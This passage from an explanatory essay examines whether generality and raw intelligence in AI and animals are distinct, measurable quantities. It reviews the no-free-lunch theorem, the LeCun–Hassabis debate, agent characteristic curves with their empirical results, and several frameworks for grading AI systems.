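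Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example from cryptography. A hash function turns text into a scrambled code that is easy to compute but, if the function is secure, practically impossible to reverse. Someone could choose a long random text, publish its code and write a tiny program that stores the original. The program could then produce the text that matches the code, which a superintelligence could not do. This is an example of raw intelligence without any breadth only if being given the answer counts as solving the problem.

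Scientific research supports the argument better. A biologist who wants to know why a crop is failing might begin with the plant's genes and end up studying soil chemistry, old weather records or a fault in the measuring equipment. Nobody can list the necessary fields in advance, because finding out which ones matter is part of the problem. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that even mathematics is like this. Its branches study objects that behave very differently, and inventing a new branch means learning to reason about objects that nobody has considered before. Engineering also requires knowledge of the physical world.

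But narrow systems can do well in parts of science, as they do in chess. The same writer mentions that narrow AI systems predict how proteins fold better than the best methods people had designed by hand. The systems didn't need to understand the rest of biology to solve this hard problem, because people had already chosen the question, collected examples of the right answers and worked out how to score a prediction. A system seems to need breadth when nobody has done this work for it. If several specialists can divide the problem between them, only the group as a whole needs to be broad.

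The breadth that research demands may also be uneven. The writer claims that a system able to invent new mathematics would also have the machinery to invent deception. A commenter replied that mathematical and social skill don't always go together, since mathematicians score higher than other people on tests of autistic traits. That is weak evidence, because autistic traits don't imply an inability to deceive, and mathematicians can do most of what other people can. An AI might have much larger gaps. It could learn enough chemistry, statistics and engineering to run a laboratory, yet be unable to follow a tune or guess why a colleague is upset. If those tasks are easier than the research, such a system would have broad knowledge but fall well short of full generality.

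## The case that neither is a single quantity

An AI that can run a laboratory but can't follow a tune is broader than a chess program. Whether it is broader than a crow depends on which tasks we count and how much weight we give each. Some researchers think cases like this show that generality, intelligence or both are not single quantities. If they are right, we can't say whether generality and intelligence rise together until we choose which abilities to measure.

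### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They call the two usual reasons for thinking it is general circular, because people who give them define generality by human tasks and then find that humans have it. The first reason is that an educated adult can plan, move around, handle objects and think abstractly. The second is that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics.

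They think evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. They consider Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards, because he loses to programs that aren't particularly hard to write.

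This example is better evidence about raw intelligence than about generality. Carlsen's defeats show how well he can do one kind of task, not that there is a kind he can't do at all. They would count as a gap in his range only if beating him were an easy problem. Goldfeder and colleagues say beating him is computationally easy, but a program that takes little effort to write may still have to examine millions of positions a second.

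Their argument about blind spots is more serious. People write the lists of tasks by which they judge breadth, so the lists leave out any task that nobody has thought of. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, made this point in a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. It is a good reason to distrust the lists, but it doesn't show how much they leave out, and the usual examples, such as echolocation, are gaps that people have already noticed.

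Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of things. If generality comes in degrees, they concede that humans have a good deal of it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed a similar tension in LeCun's views. LeCun denies that there is any such thing as AGI, but he expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which would meet most people's definition of AGI.

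### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. In their wording, no single algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready's theorem of 1997 is more exact. It concerns a search through a finite set of options, where a problem f gives each option one of a finite number of values. An algorithm tries options one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the values it has found to choose what to try next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m and any sequence of m values d,

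Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), added up over every possible problem f

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the values d in its first m tries on problem f. If performance depends only on the values found, the two algorithms must have the same average performance.

Suppose three closed boxes, A, B and C, each either hold a prize or are empty. That makes eight possible arrangements. One player opens A and then B. Another opens A, then B if A held a prize or C if it didn't. The table gives the number of arrangements in which each player finds at least one prize.

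| Arrangements | A, then B | A, then B or C |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 6 | 6 |
| The 4 where A and B are alike | 2 | 3 |
| The 4 where A and B differ | 4 | 3 |

The cleverer-looking strategy does no better on average across all eight arrangements. Of the arrangements that fit what a player has seen so far, exactly half have a prize in any given unopened box, so earlier results don't help predict later ones. But if A and B are always alike, an empty A means an empty B, and the player who switches to C does better.

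The theorem therefore depends on giving every possible problem the same weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn. With 100 boxes, fewer than one arrangement in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of the contents. The world people and animals live in is far more regular. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

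The no-free-lunch theorem can't show that humans are specialists in any interesting sense, because a person, a chess program and a random guesser all do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem rules out a system that beats all others on that average, but hardly anyone who calls humans general means that they are such a system.

### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

In December 2025, LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in whatever it is learning. But he argued that a general architecture could in principle learn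 anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are both approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation.

Hassabis is right that failing at some possible problems doesn't make a mind narrow. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, an unsigned reply to LeCun, makes the same point and adds that people can solve more problems by using proofs, symbols and other tools that don't rely on human intuition.

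The comparison with Turing machines is weaker. In response to the threshold argument, cfoster0 objected that very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Turing-completeness therefore can't explain why a person is more general than an old home computer. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to learn it. The home computer can run a program that translates French, but somebody else has to write it.

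Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, finite memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Ten yes-or-no inputs can combine in 1,024 ways, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. A patient person could follow any one of those rules by looking up the answer in a table with 1,024 rows. But with 300 inputs, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical machine could store most of the rules for 300 inputs either, so by this argument every physical machine is narrow too.

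Hassabis's examples of human achievement are better evidence. LeCun had said that people "suck" at chess because they can't search enough positions or hold them in memory. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is a slightly awkward example, because people designed the game to suit themselves. The 747 is stronger evidence that human range extends well beyond the tasks of the past, because it had to obey laws of aerodynamics that nobody designed to suit people. It still doesn't show that the range has no limits, or that a single property of the brain produces it.

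### Whether breadth costs depth

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at them. This is a separate argument, since energy isn't part of the theorem.

Suppose a system has 12 units of energy, and each unit used on one kind of task raises the difficulty it can manage there by 1. It could reach difficulty 12 in one kind of task or 3 in each of four. Generality and raw intelligence are then not causally independent, because spreading the energy over more kinds of task lowers the difficulty the system can reach in each. A system with 48 units could reach 12 in all four. If some systems have far more energy than others, generality and raw intelligence could rise together across the population even though every system faces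 the trade-off.

The trade-off also shrinks if the tasks share machinery. If the system with 12 units spent 6 on something useful for all four kinds of task and divided the rest equally, it would reach 7.5 in each instead of 3. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they have a common structure. Learning them together can also cause "negative transfer", where tasks compete for the same capacity and performance gets worse. They expect a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist like DeepMind's AlphaFold, unless it develops specialised parts inside. So they disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how much different tasks overlap, which the theorem can't settle.

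They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at anything humans do and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They note that this resembles Chollet's view of intelligence, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

Learning speed alone can't replace generality. One system might learn ten kinds of task in an hour each and never learn the other ninety, while another learns all hundred in a week each. Choosing between them requires deciding how much range matters. Goldfeder and colleagues shift the question from what a system can do to what it can learn, but their proposal still includes range, which they limit to tasks with "utility", a term they leave undefined.

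### Many abilities and no agreed weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees, but they argue that it varies along a huge number of dimensions because there are so many possible goals and environments. A model that produces a single score would need a list of task types, a weight for each and a rule for combining the results, and they argue that any choice of these is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 on one such model and very differently on another that is equally plausible.

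The ranking of two systems can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose one system scores 9 for vision and 3 for language, while another scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, the first leads by 6 to 5.5. If language carries 60 percent of the weight, the first loses by 5.4 to 5.8, though neither system has changed. But a system that scored 3 and 2 would come last with any weights, so some comparisons don't depend on them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

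Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject human performance as a way of choosing the weights. People need very particular surroundings and would achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. They also can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why apes aren't the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too.

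How much the weights matter depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Suppose there are ten abilities that all vary by the same amount, and every pair has the same correlation, r. Two researchers each average five of them, with no ability in common. The correlation between their scores is then

5r/(1 + 4r)

This is zero if r is zero, 0.36 if r is 0.1 and 0.83 if r is 0.5. With strong correlations, the two researchers would rank most systems in much the same order even though they measured entirely different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They think IQ tests reflect a wider set of abilities in humans at best, and that a language model's high score isn't evidence of similar breadth. Their case against a single number therefore rests partly on a prediction that the correlations are weak, which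 evidence on animals and AI systems could confirm or undermine.

Generality and raw intelligence need not be independent just because many abilities can vary separately. For example, there could be two abilities, each either high or low, and four equally common systems, one for each combination.

| Abilities | Highest level reached | Kinds of task done at the high level | Share of kinds done up to its own limit |
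|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 2 | 1 |
| High, low | High | 1 | 1/2 |
| Low, high | High | 1 | 1/2 |
| Low, low | Low | 0 | 1 |

Across the four systems, the two abilities are uncorrelated. If breadth means the number of kinds of task a system does at the high level, it correlates with the highest level reached at 0.82. If breadth means the share of kinds a system handles up to its own limit, the correlation is −0.58, because the system with two low abilities handles every kind up to its low limit. The same four systems can therefore seem to support either side. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view implies a stronger independence among abilities, but it doesn't predict how generality and raw intelligence will correlate until someone chooses how to summarise those abilities.

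### Savant systems

Schneider, whose account Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, calls an AI "strict AGI" if nobody could distinguish its behaviour on ordinary mental tasks from a normal human's. A "savant system" falls below that standard in some abilities and exceeds it in at least one. She classes today's chatbots as savant systems. They are much less specialised than chess programs and already surpass people in several ways, but they have failed at tasks that adults find basic, such as counting. To turn a chatbot into strict AGI, developers would have to remove some of its superhuman skills as well as repair its weaknesses.

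She concludes that strict AGI need not come before superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Suppose a normal human scores 5 on each of three abilities. An AI might start at 1, 9 and 2, improve to 2, 10 and 3, and later reach 6, 12 and 9. At the middle stage its average is 5, the same as the human's, but its individual scores are very different. At the last stage it exceeds the human on all three abilities without ever having been strict AGI. Anyone waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning would not have seen one before the AI surpassed humans.

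Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain. Every climber who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. They then reject the comparison's assumption that the mountain has a well-defined height. But Schneider's conclusion holds even if intelligence can be averaged into one number. It also doesn't imply that an AI's weaknesses will last, since a savant system could lose its gaps one by one. How uneven real systems are has to be measured.

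Unevenness also makes single failures hard to interpret. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and that this doesn't show people lack general intelligence. Their reply is fair for a single odd mistake, but failure at a large share of easy tasks would be good evidence against a system's generality, however strange its intelligence was.

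### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want to keep the term "generality" but not "intelligence." They identify three assumptions behind attempts to measure the intelligence of language models, and they accept the first and reject the other two. The first, "generality," is that developers should aim for systems that do many tasks. The second, "stability," is that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability. The third, "realism," is that intelligence is a real property that explains success.

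Dhar and colleagues' formal argument starts with a collection of tasks, Q, which sets how often each task comes up. If f(t) is a model's score from 0 to 1 on task t, its generality is the average of f(t) over Q. The stability assumption replaces Q with a fixed list, and the realism assumption adds a hidden set of numbers, I, that affects each task's score through a rule for that task. Since the average can be calculated without a fixed list or a hidden I, they call generality independent of the other assumptions, meaning that someone can accept it without accepting them. This differs from cubefox's claim, which is about whether two properties of a system vary together.

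In the paper's example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for generality trains a robot in all three sports and succeeds. The one who relies on stability trains a robot only in handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third, a realist, looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", but no finite set of numbers can capture the conflicting demands of the three sports.

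The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the first engineer knew about polo in advance. The definitions also don't imply that the realist must fail, because a hidden I made up of three numbers, one for each sport, would reproduce any robot's scores exactly. That would be a poor explanation, but the argument can't rule out realism without some limit on what counts as I. The successful robot also learns a representation that transfers across all three sports, which is rather like the shared capacity a realist would look for.

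Dhar and colleagues have a better objection to realism. Scores could correlate because tasks overlap, as in the sampling theory of the g factor. They argue that, by Occam's razor, there is then no need for intelligence as a further explanation. Evaluation therefore doesn't need to assume a hidden power, but one could still exist.

They also present a theorem in favour of testing models on many tasks. They claim that if a test uses n tasks with m examples each, the error in estimating average performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). This doesn't follow from the previous step, which gives an error of roughly 1/√m + 1/√n, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 examples from each of 25 tasks, the previous step gives 0.3 and the claimed result gives 0.02. Testing more tasks does improve the estimate of the average, but it would do so equally if intelligence were a single real property.

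An average can hide important differences, as Dhar and colleagues point out, because one model may fail on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. They therefore turn to the agent characteristic curve, a plot of a system's success rate against task difficulty that they take from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They define generality a second time, as 1/S, where S is the spread of successes along the difficulty scale:

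S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty and h̄ is the average difficulty of the system's successes.

As written, this formula makes generality fall when raw intelligence rises, so it can't be used to test whether the two vary independently. For a system that solves every task up to difficulty c and nothing harder, S² is c³/12. Such a system has a generality of about 3.5 if c is 1 and about 0.4 if c is 4, although it solves everything within its limit in both cases. A system that solved only half of the tasks at each difficulty up to the same limit would count as more general than one that solved them all.

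The curve also brings back something very like the raw intelligence that Dhar and colleagues wanted to drop. Raw intelligence is now how far the curve extends along the difficulty scale. This doesn't assume a hidden power, so their case against realism doesn't apply to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is harder to avoid, because the curve puts every task on one scale of difficulty. For Dhar and colleagues, difficulty rises with the resources needed to solve a task, but a task that takes few resources for a brain may take many for a computer, and a different scale would change the curve.

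## Whether the two can be measured separately

Dhar and colleagues borrowed the agent characteristic curve but changed its formula for generality. The original formula, from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, doesn't lower a system's generality score for solving harder problems. With the original formula, researchers can get two scores from a single curve for a person, an animal or a machine, and check whether the scores are correlated.

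### From one curve to two scores

The curve plots ψ(h), the share of tasks at difficulty h that an agent solves, against h. Most curves fall as h increases, because agents fail more often on harder tasks, but some are very jagged. One computer program's curve rose and fell so often that its slope meant very little, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore chose to measure areas instead.

Raw intelligence is the area under the curve:

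Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder scores 4. Every level of difficulty carries the same weight, however many tasks the test has at that level, so adding more easy tasks wouldn't favour agents that are good at them.

Generality depends on where the successes lie along the scale, which requires a second integral:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

M is large when many of the successes are on difficult tasks. For a given Ψ, it is smallest when the successes fill the easy end of the scale without any gaps, and 2M then equals Ψ². The spread, S, measures how far an agent departs from that pattern:

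S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. An agent that solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality. Most agents have a zone where they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and S reflects the width of that zone. If the curve's fall follows a normal distribution, S is that distribution's standard deviation.

These four invented agents all take a test with difficulties from 0 to 10.

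| Agent | Raw intelligence (Ψ) | M | Spread (S) | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 4, nothing harder | 4 | 8 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves 40% at every difficulty | 4 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Solves everything up to 8, nothing harder | 8 | 32 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves 80% at every difficulty | 8 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

All four combinations exist, so the formulas don't force the two scores to rise or fall together. The 40 percent agent could be a specialist that can do four out of ten kinds of task, even at their hardest, and fails at the other six even when they are trivial.

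Fully general agents are also easier to predict. The agent with a limit of 8 can do everything that the agent with a limit of 4 can do, but the 80 percent agent may fail at tasks that the 40 percent agent solves.

The 40 and 80 percent agents are equally unaffected by difficulty, yet their spreads differ, because the test stops at 10 and leaves the more successful agent less room to spread out. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also put generality on a scale from −1 to +1. If q is the highest difficulty in the test, a flat curve always has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ). An agent that solves only the hardest tasks has twice that. Their formula is based on

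x = S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ)) − 1

which is −1 for a fully general agent, 0 for a flat curve and +1 for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks. As printed, the formula takes the square root of x and then reverses the sign. But x is negative for most real agents, and a negative number has no real square root. They presumably meant to take the root of x without its minus sign, and then give the result the opposite sign to x. On that reading, an agent whose success falls in a straight line from 100 percent at difficulty 0 to nothing at 8 has a normalised generality of 0.88. Without the root it would be 0.78. Either way, agents come out in the same order.

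A flat curve can reflect unreliability as well as specialisation. Someone whose attention wanders might solve 40 percent of tasks at every level without being better at any particular kind. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the same idea, deals with this by counting a task as solved only if the agent would succeed on most attempts, for example 70 percent of them. But if a person tries each task only once, we can't tell how often they would succeed, so the curve mixes unreliability with specialisation.

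### What the tests found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the two scores to people, other animals and machines. The last column of the table gives the correlation between raw intelligence and normalised generality.

| Test | Who or what took it | Average normalised generality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
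| Object recognition | People, macaques, six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty by similar flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty by decision tree | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess tournament, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari games, difficulty by human score | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
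| Atari games, difficulty by rank | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Video-game competition | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Ape test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

(Their figures for a second chess tournament are identical to those for the letter series and contradict their own description of it, so they may be a copying error.)

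Nine of the twelve correlations are between −0.2 and 0.2. In the mazes, people had to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible, and difficulty depended on features such as maze size and the number of steps. How hard a maze someone could solve barely predicted how consistently they did on easier ones. About 13 percent did worse on the easier mazes. They may have relied on a strategy that only suits some mazes, such as staying near the middle.

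The clearest case of the two scores differing in an individual system comes from the letter series test, which asks for the next letter in a sequence or for a missing one. The difficulty of each series was measured with Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that can produce the series with the time the program takes to run. Two simple programs, built to look for arithmetic progressions, scored between 11 and 12 for raw intelligence, among the better results for machines. They could solve some difficult series that followed such a progression but failed at easy ones that followed a different pattern. Most people were more general than either program. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared one human participant directly with one of the programs and found that the participant had lower raw intelligence but higher generality.

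The same test also shows that a generality score can mean little. Several programs each gave a single letter as the answer to every problem, and nearly all of them scored low for generality. The exception was the one that always answered "a", because "a" happened to be the right answer to a few easy problems.

Object recognition is the only test in which the two scores were strongly correlated. Participants saw a distorted picture of, for example, a zebra for a tenth of a second, then chose between two clear pictures. People came first for both generality and raw intelligence, and one neural network came second for both. But there were only eight groups, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the design produced the correlation. The pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty, and over such a narrow range a group that does well tends to have a curve that ends in a steep drop,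 which looks like high generality. The human result also pooled 1,472 people. If different people failed on different pictures, averaging would partly hide their individual gaps.

The rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already met, with up to 72 odours to remember. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct answers until the first mistake, which assumes that a rat's memory works perfectly up to some number of odours and then fails. These rats' curves were instead nearly flat, with a slight decline that began early and continued for a long time. Either the rats weren't general or the number of odours isn't what makes a trial hard for a rat, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the average generality of a group as a sign of how well the chosen difficulty explains its behaviour. The correlation is also very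 uncertain, because with only ten rats, a measured value of 0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.7.

### Consistency within one kind of task

Most of these tests contain only one kind of task, which is a more serious problem. A person who scores high for generality on the mazes is consistent at mazes, but the score doesn't show whether they can cook or read a map.

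The chess results show this clearly. Each opponent counted as a task, and stronger opponents were harder tasks, so a program was general if it beat the weak opponents and lost only to the strong ones. The twelve programs had an average generality of 0.73, far above the 0.31 for people on mazes, although a chess program is the standard example of a narrow system. Similarly, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that basic learning programs were more general than people with about the same raw intelligence, but the test used only simple environments that give rewards and left out nearly everything else that people can do.

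The Atari games, the video-game competition and the ape tests come closer to answering the question, because they include different kinds of task. Their correlations range from −0.17 to 0.14, which fits the view that generality and raw intelligence are largely independent. But 45 video games still cover a narrow range of tasks, and no obvious property of the games could put them on one scale of difficulty.

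Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore derived difficulty from the results of other players. In one version, a system passed a game if it did at least as well as a human reference, and difficulty depended on how systems performed against that reference. In another, difficulty depended on how a score ranked among all the systems. The choice of version changed the correlation from −0.01 to −0.17, even though the systems' play was the same.

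Difficulty of this kind also depends on who else takes the test. Suppose three people can solve puzzle A but not puzzle B. By their results, A is easy and B is hard. If ten copies of a program that solves only B then join the test, ten of the thirteen test-takers fail A and three fail B. B now counts as the easier puzzle, and the three people appear to be specialists who can solve only the harder one, even though nobody's abilities have changed. Deriving difficulty from the task itself avoids this problem.

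### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Psychologists debate a related question, whether abilities are less correlated among more intelligent people. Spearman compared a group of people of normal ability with a group of low ability. According to Hernández-Orallo, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group, so the g factor accounted for less of the variation among the abler people. Spearman compared this to diminishing returns in economics, where adding more of one input eventually stops helping much, and the pattern became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Other researchers have replicated it many times.

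In the 1980s, the psychologists Detterman and Daniel suggested that a weakness in some central process limits everything else a person does. People without such a weakness can be much better at some things than others. If so, among more intelligent people, a score on one test would be a poorer guide to scores on the rest.

But the tests themselves may produce the pattern. Suppose two tests each have five problems, of difficulty 1 to 5, and everyone is fully general, solving all the problems on both tests up to a personal limit. People with limits from 1 to 5 get different scores from one another, but each person gets the same score on both tests, so the correlation is perfect. People with limits from 6 to 10 all get full marks on both tests, so there is no variation to correlate. If the problems were of difficulty 6 to 10 instead, the abler group's scores would also correlate perfectly.

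There is some evidence that this happens with real people. When Fogarty and Stankov gave a more able group harder problems than a less able group, the correlations were higher in the abler group, contrary to Spearman's law of diminishing returns. That is a good reason to doubt the usual interpretation of the law, though one experiment doesn't account for every replication.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restate the law as a claim that more intelligent individuals should be less general. Their results mostly contradict this version. The correlation between intelligence and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 among the 48 people who did the letter series. The only clear decline was in one of the two analyses of iris classifiers.

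These results don't refute Spearman's original law, which is about how strongly tests correlate within a group. The two invented tests show that this correlation can disappear without anyone becoming less general. The mazes and letter series also can't show whether intelligent people have more uneven abilities across different kinds of task, because each test contains only one kind.

The two ideas are still connected. Hernández-Orallo calculates that if everyone were fully general, and people's limits and problem difficulties followed the same bell curve, single problems would correlate at about 0.47 on average, and tests made from random groups of those problems at more than 0.99. A positive manifold could therefore arise just because each person solves the easier problems and fails the harder ones. But it could also arise if each person had the same success rate at every difficulty and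 that rate varied between people.

### How far the difficulty scale decides the answer

In the iris results, changing the difficulty scale changes the sign of the correlation between generality and raw intelligence. The task is to identify the species of 150 flowers from the length and width of their petals and sepals. The correlation is −0.32 when a flower counts as hard if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. With the same flowers and classifiers, it is 0.11 when a flower counts as hard if a decision tree needs many tests to identify it.

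The leading systems also change with the measure. On the first, a neural network has the highest raw intelligence and a type of decision tree is the most general. On the second, a linear discriminant, which separates the species with straight boundaries, has the highest raw intelligence, and a support vector machine is the most general.

Two difficulty scales can put every task in the same order and still give different results. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that raw intelligence changes if the researcher stretches the scale, for example by taking logarithms. The table below shows how much this can matter for the four agents from the earlier test. One new scale replaces each difficulty h with √(10h), and the other with h²/10. Both still run from 0 to 10, and neither changes which of two tasks is harder.

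| | Original scale | √(10h) | h²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw intelligence of the agent that solves everything up to 4 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Raw intelligence of the 40% agent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Raw intelligence of the agent that solves everything up to 8 | 8 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Raw intelligence of the 80% agent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation with normalised generality | 0 | 0.44 | −0.41 |

Normalised generality stays the same on all three scales, because changing the scale doesn't alter the shape of a step or a flat curve. But raw intelligence changes, so the two properties can look unrelated, positively related or negatively related depending on how far apart the researcher places the tasks.

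Hernández-Orallo prefers scales with units that add up, such as the number of things to remember, where ten odours and another ten make twenty. This would rule out some arbitrary stretching, but it isn't enough on its own, because the rats' scale had such units and still explained little of their behaviour. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, and Levin's Kt is one candidate. It predicted fairly well which letter series people found hard, but letter series are much easier to describe to a computer than finding food or calming a child.

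The scores can show that a particular system is uneven on a particular set of tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about how generality and raw intelligence correlate overall.

### Levels based on human performance

"Levels of AGI" compares AI systems with people, so it doesn't need a difficulty scale. Its lowest level of AI performance, "emerging", is roughly that of an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system's generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a level the researcher chooses.

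Breadth and depth therefore depend on each other in this framework. Suppose an AI reaches the 95th percentile on 10 tasks out of 100, the 60th on 80 more, and fails the rest. It is general at the competent level but narrow at the expert level. Raising the standard can only reduce the number of tasks that meet it, so the same AI seems less broad as the required depth increases. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid this by judging each agent up to its own limit.

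A percentile also doesn't measure difficulty. A noughts-and-crosses program that never makes a mistake would match or beat every human player, but the problem it solves is easy.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades generality from 0 to 5. A system at level 0 can't perform any task. A system at level 1 has mastered a single task, at level 2 a closely related set of tasks such as board games, and at level 3 several domains that need different mental abilities. Systems at level 4 can handle most domains of human thought, and those at level 5 can handle all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, from a single direct goal to many subgoals it has to balance and put in order.

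| System | Generality | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 |

The Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for goal complexity and lower for generality. The two chatbots have the same generality but differ in the goals they can manage. These examples suggest that generality can stay the same while something like depth increases. However, goal complexity isn't the same as raw intelligence. AlphaGo scores only 2 for goal complexity because it has a single goal, although it solved one of the hardest problems in AI at the time.

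Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also assigned the grades by judgement rather than calculating them from test results. The scale is too coarse to show small gains in breadth, and its top two levels refer to human tasks, so a mouse could never reach them, even if it handled everything within its own limits equally well. The five levels are useful for comparing AI products, but they can't be used to test whether generality and raw intelligence vary independently across species.

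### Measuring how well a system learns

All these measures can describe what a system already does, while Chollet's concerns how efficiently it learns. In a simplified form, a system's score on one task is

unfamiliarity of the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

provided that it learns the task well enough. The overall score averages this over all the tasks in the chosen scope. A system that needs a million examples to learn a game scores far less than one that needs ten, even if they end up playing equally well.

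But like Legg and Hutter's formula, this measure gives a single number that doesn't separate range from depth. Suppose the scope has four kinds of task. One learner copes with a task of unfamiliarity 8 in one kind, using 2 units of knowledge and experience, and fails at the other three. It scores 4 for that kind and 0 for the others, so it averages 1. Another learner copes with tasks of unfamiliarity 2 in all four kinds, using 2 units each time. It scores 1 for each kind, so it also averages 1.

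Chollet's idea could be combined with the agent characteristic curve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest testing how well systems learn new skills, with difficulty depending on how much exploration or training they get. The curve would then show whether a system can learn most kinds of task up to some level. But skills build on one another, as when an animal has to recognise food before it can learn where to find it, so the tasks form a network and don't fit neatly along a single line. The researchers describe this approach as a future research programme.

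### Eighteen scales instead of one

A newer method, from *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), rates each problem on eighteen scales instead of a single scale of difficulty. Some scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, some cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the problem is. Written instructions explain what each level requires, from 0 to "5 and above". The language model GPT-4o used these instructions to rate 16,108 problems from 20 AI benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

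Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and drew 18 curves for each, which gave each model a profile of 18 levels. Because the ratings depend on the problems and the instructions, adding another model to the study doesn't change the other models' scores.

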